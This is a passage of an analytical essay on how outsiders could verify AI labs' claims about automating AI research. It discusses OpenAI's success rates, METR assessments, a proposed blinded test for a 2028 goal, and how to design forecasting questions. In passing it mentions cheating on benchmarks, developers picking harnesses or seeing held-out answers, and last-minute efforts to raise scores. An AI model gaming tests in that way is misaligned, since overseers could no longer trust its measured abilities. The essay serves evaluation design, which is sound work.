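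The September success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, which adds another source of error.

None of this shows that OpenAI inflated its claim. If it had wanted only to impress, it probably would not have published how often its agents needed help, or that high-level planning was still a minimal part of their work. In interviews for the November update, researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training said that people had come up with all the main ideas behind the latest models. The evidence suggests that the assistant is useful and improving quickly, but whether it counts as an intern depends on a standard that OpenAI never stated.

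Outside evidence is indirect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that, in tests of public models, the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates deserve caution because, in an earlier METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

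### How outsiders could judge the 2028 goal

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". The agents of 2026 arguably do that already, so an independent judge would need to publish a stricter definition well before the deadline.

One possible test would start with 100 research projects that OpenAI's staff have proposed but not begun. An outside body would randomly assign half to the AI system and half to human teams with the same computing budget. The projects would have to cover every stage of research. Epoch AI divides research into six stages, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings, and OpenAI already uses that scheme to classify its agents' work. Outside researchers would grade the results without knowing who had produced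 them. Abandoned and unclear projects would count as failures for both groups, and the judge would report every human intervention.

Even this test would be imprecise. If the system's true success rate were 80%, the result from 50 projects would typically be off by almost 6 points, so the judge would have trouble telling 75% from 85%. Repeating the test every six months from 2027 would add data and make a last-minute effort to raise the score less useful.

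The judge would also need the right to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest precedent. METR investigated for 11 weeks with a high level of access and could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers know about the redactions but still can't check the reasoning. For the 2028 goal, OpenAI could agree in advance not to redact the success rate or the number of interventions, since a rival couldn't learn how to build the system from either.

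### Questions whose answer no interested party controls

A forecasting question needs a rule for deciding the answer, and a careless rule can let someone with a stake in the answer decide it. "Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by March 2028?" is a poor question if an announcement by OpenAI is enough to settle it. "Will a model score 90% on this benchmark?" is only slightly better, because the developer may choose the harness, the number of attempts and the result to publish.

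A better question would specify the organisation running the test, the test version, the harness and the number of attempts. It also needs a rule for scoring cheating, since METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, and a fallback in case the benchmark turns out to be faulty, as both SWE-bench sets did. The writer might name a second benchmark, or cancel the question if an independent audit finds that more than a set share of tasks are broken.

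Calling a test "held-out" does not guarantee that the developer hasn't seen the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for developing FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. A forecasting question should therefore require the tester to disclose who paid for the test and who has seen the answers.

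Tests about the future avoid that problem. In ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute created, AI models estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet. As Epoch AI points out, nobody can leak the answers because they don't exist yet. New questions also keep replacing the old ones. But ForecastBench measures forecasting skill, which may be a poor guide to ability in research or programming. For other abilities, Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, or tasks that a program generates at test time.

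Artificial general intelligence is too broad a condition for any test, so the Institute asks whether more than half of its own panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. Its written definition requires a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. No developer controls the panel's vote, but panelists read public announcements, which could influence them.

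A panel vote also needs careful wording. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would eventually describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid. That 30% is a forecast of disagreement within the panel, not the probability of rapid progress. The Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the confusion.

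Even when the rule is sound, people can disagree about what the answer would imply. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Institute because experts interpret measurements of AI research ability so differently. Conditional questions can help. A forecaster might estimate how much faster new models will arrive if an outside test finds that AI systems complete 80% of month-long research projects, and how much faster if it finds 20%. Once the test result is known, observers can compare the matching estimate with what happens next.

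A forecast can become a target once enough people act on it. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that progressed more slowly than the predicted rate would fall behind. Chipmakers kept up with that rate by making denser chips, so what the number measured improved along with it.
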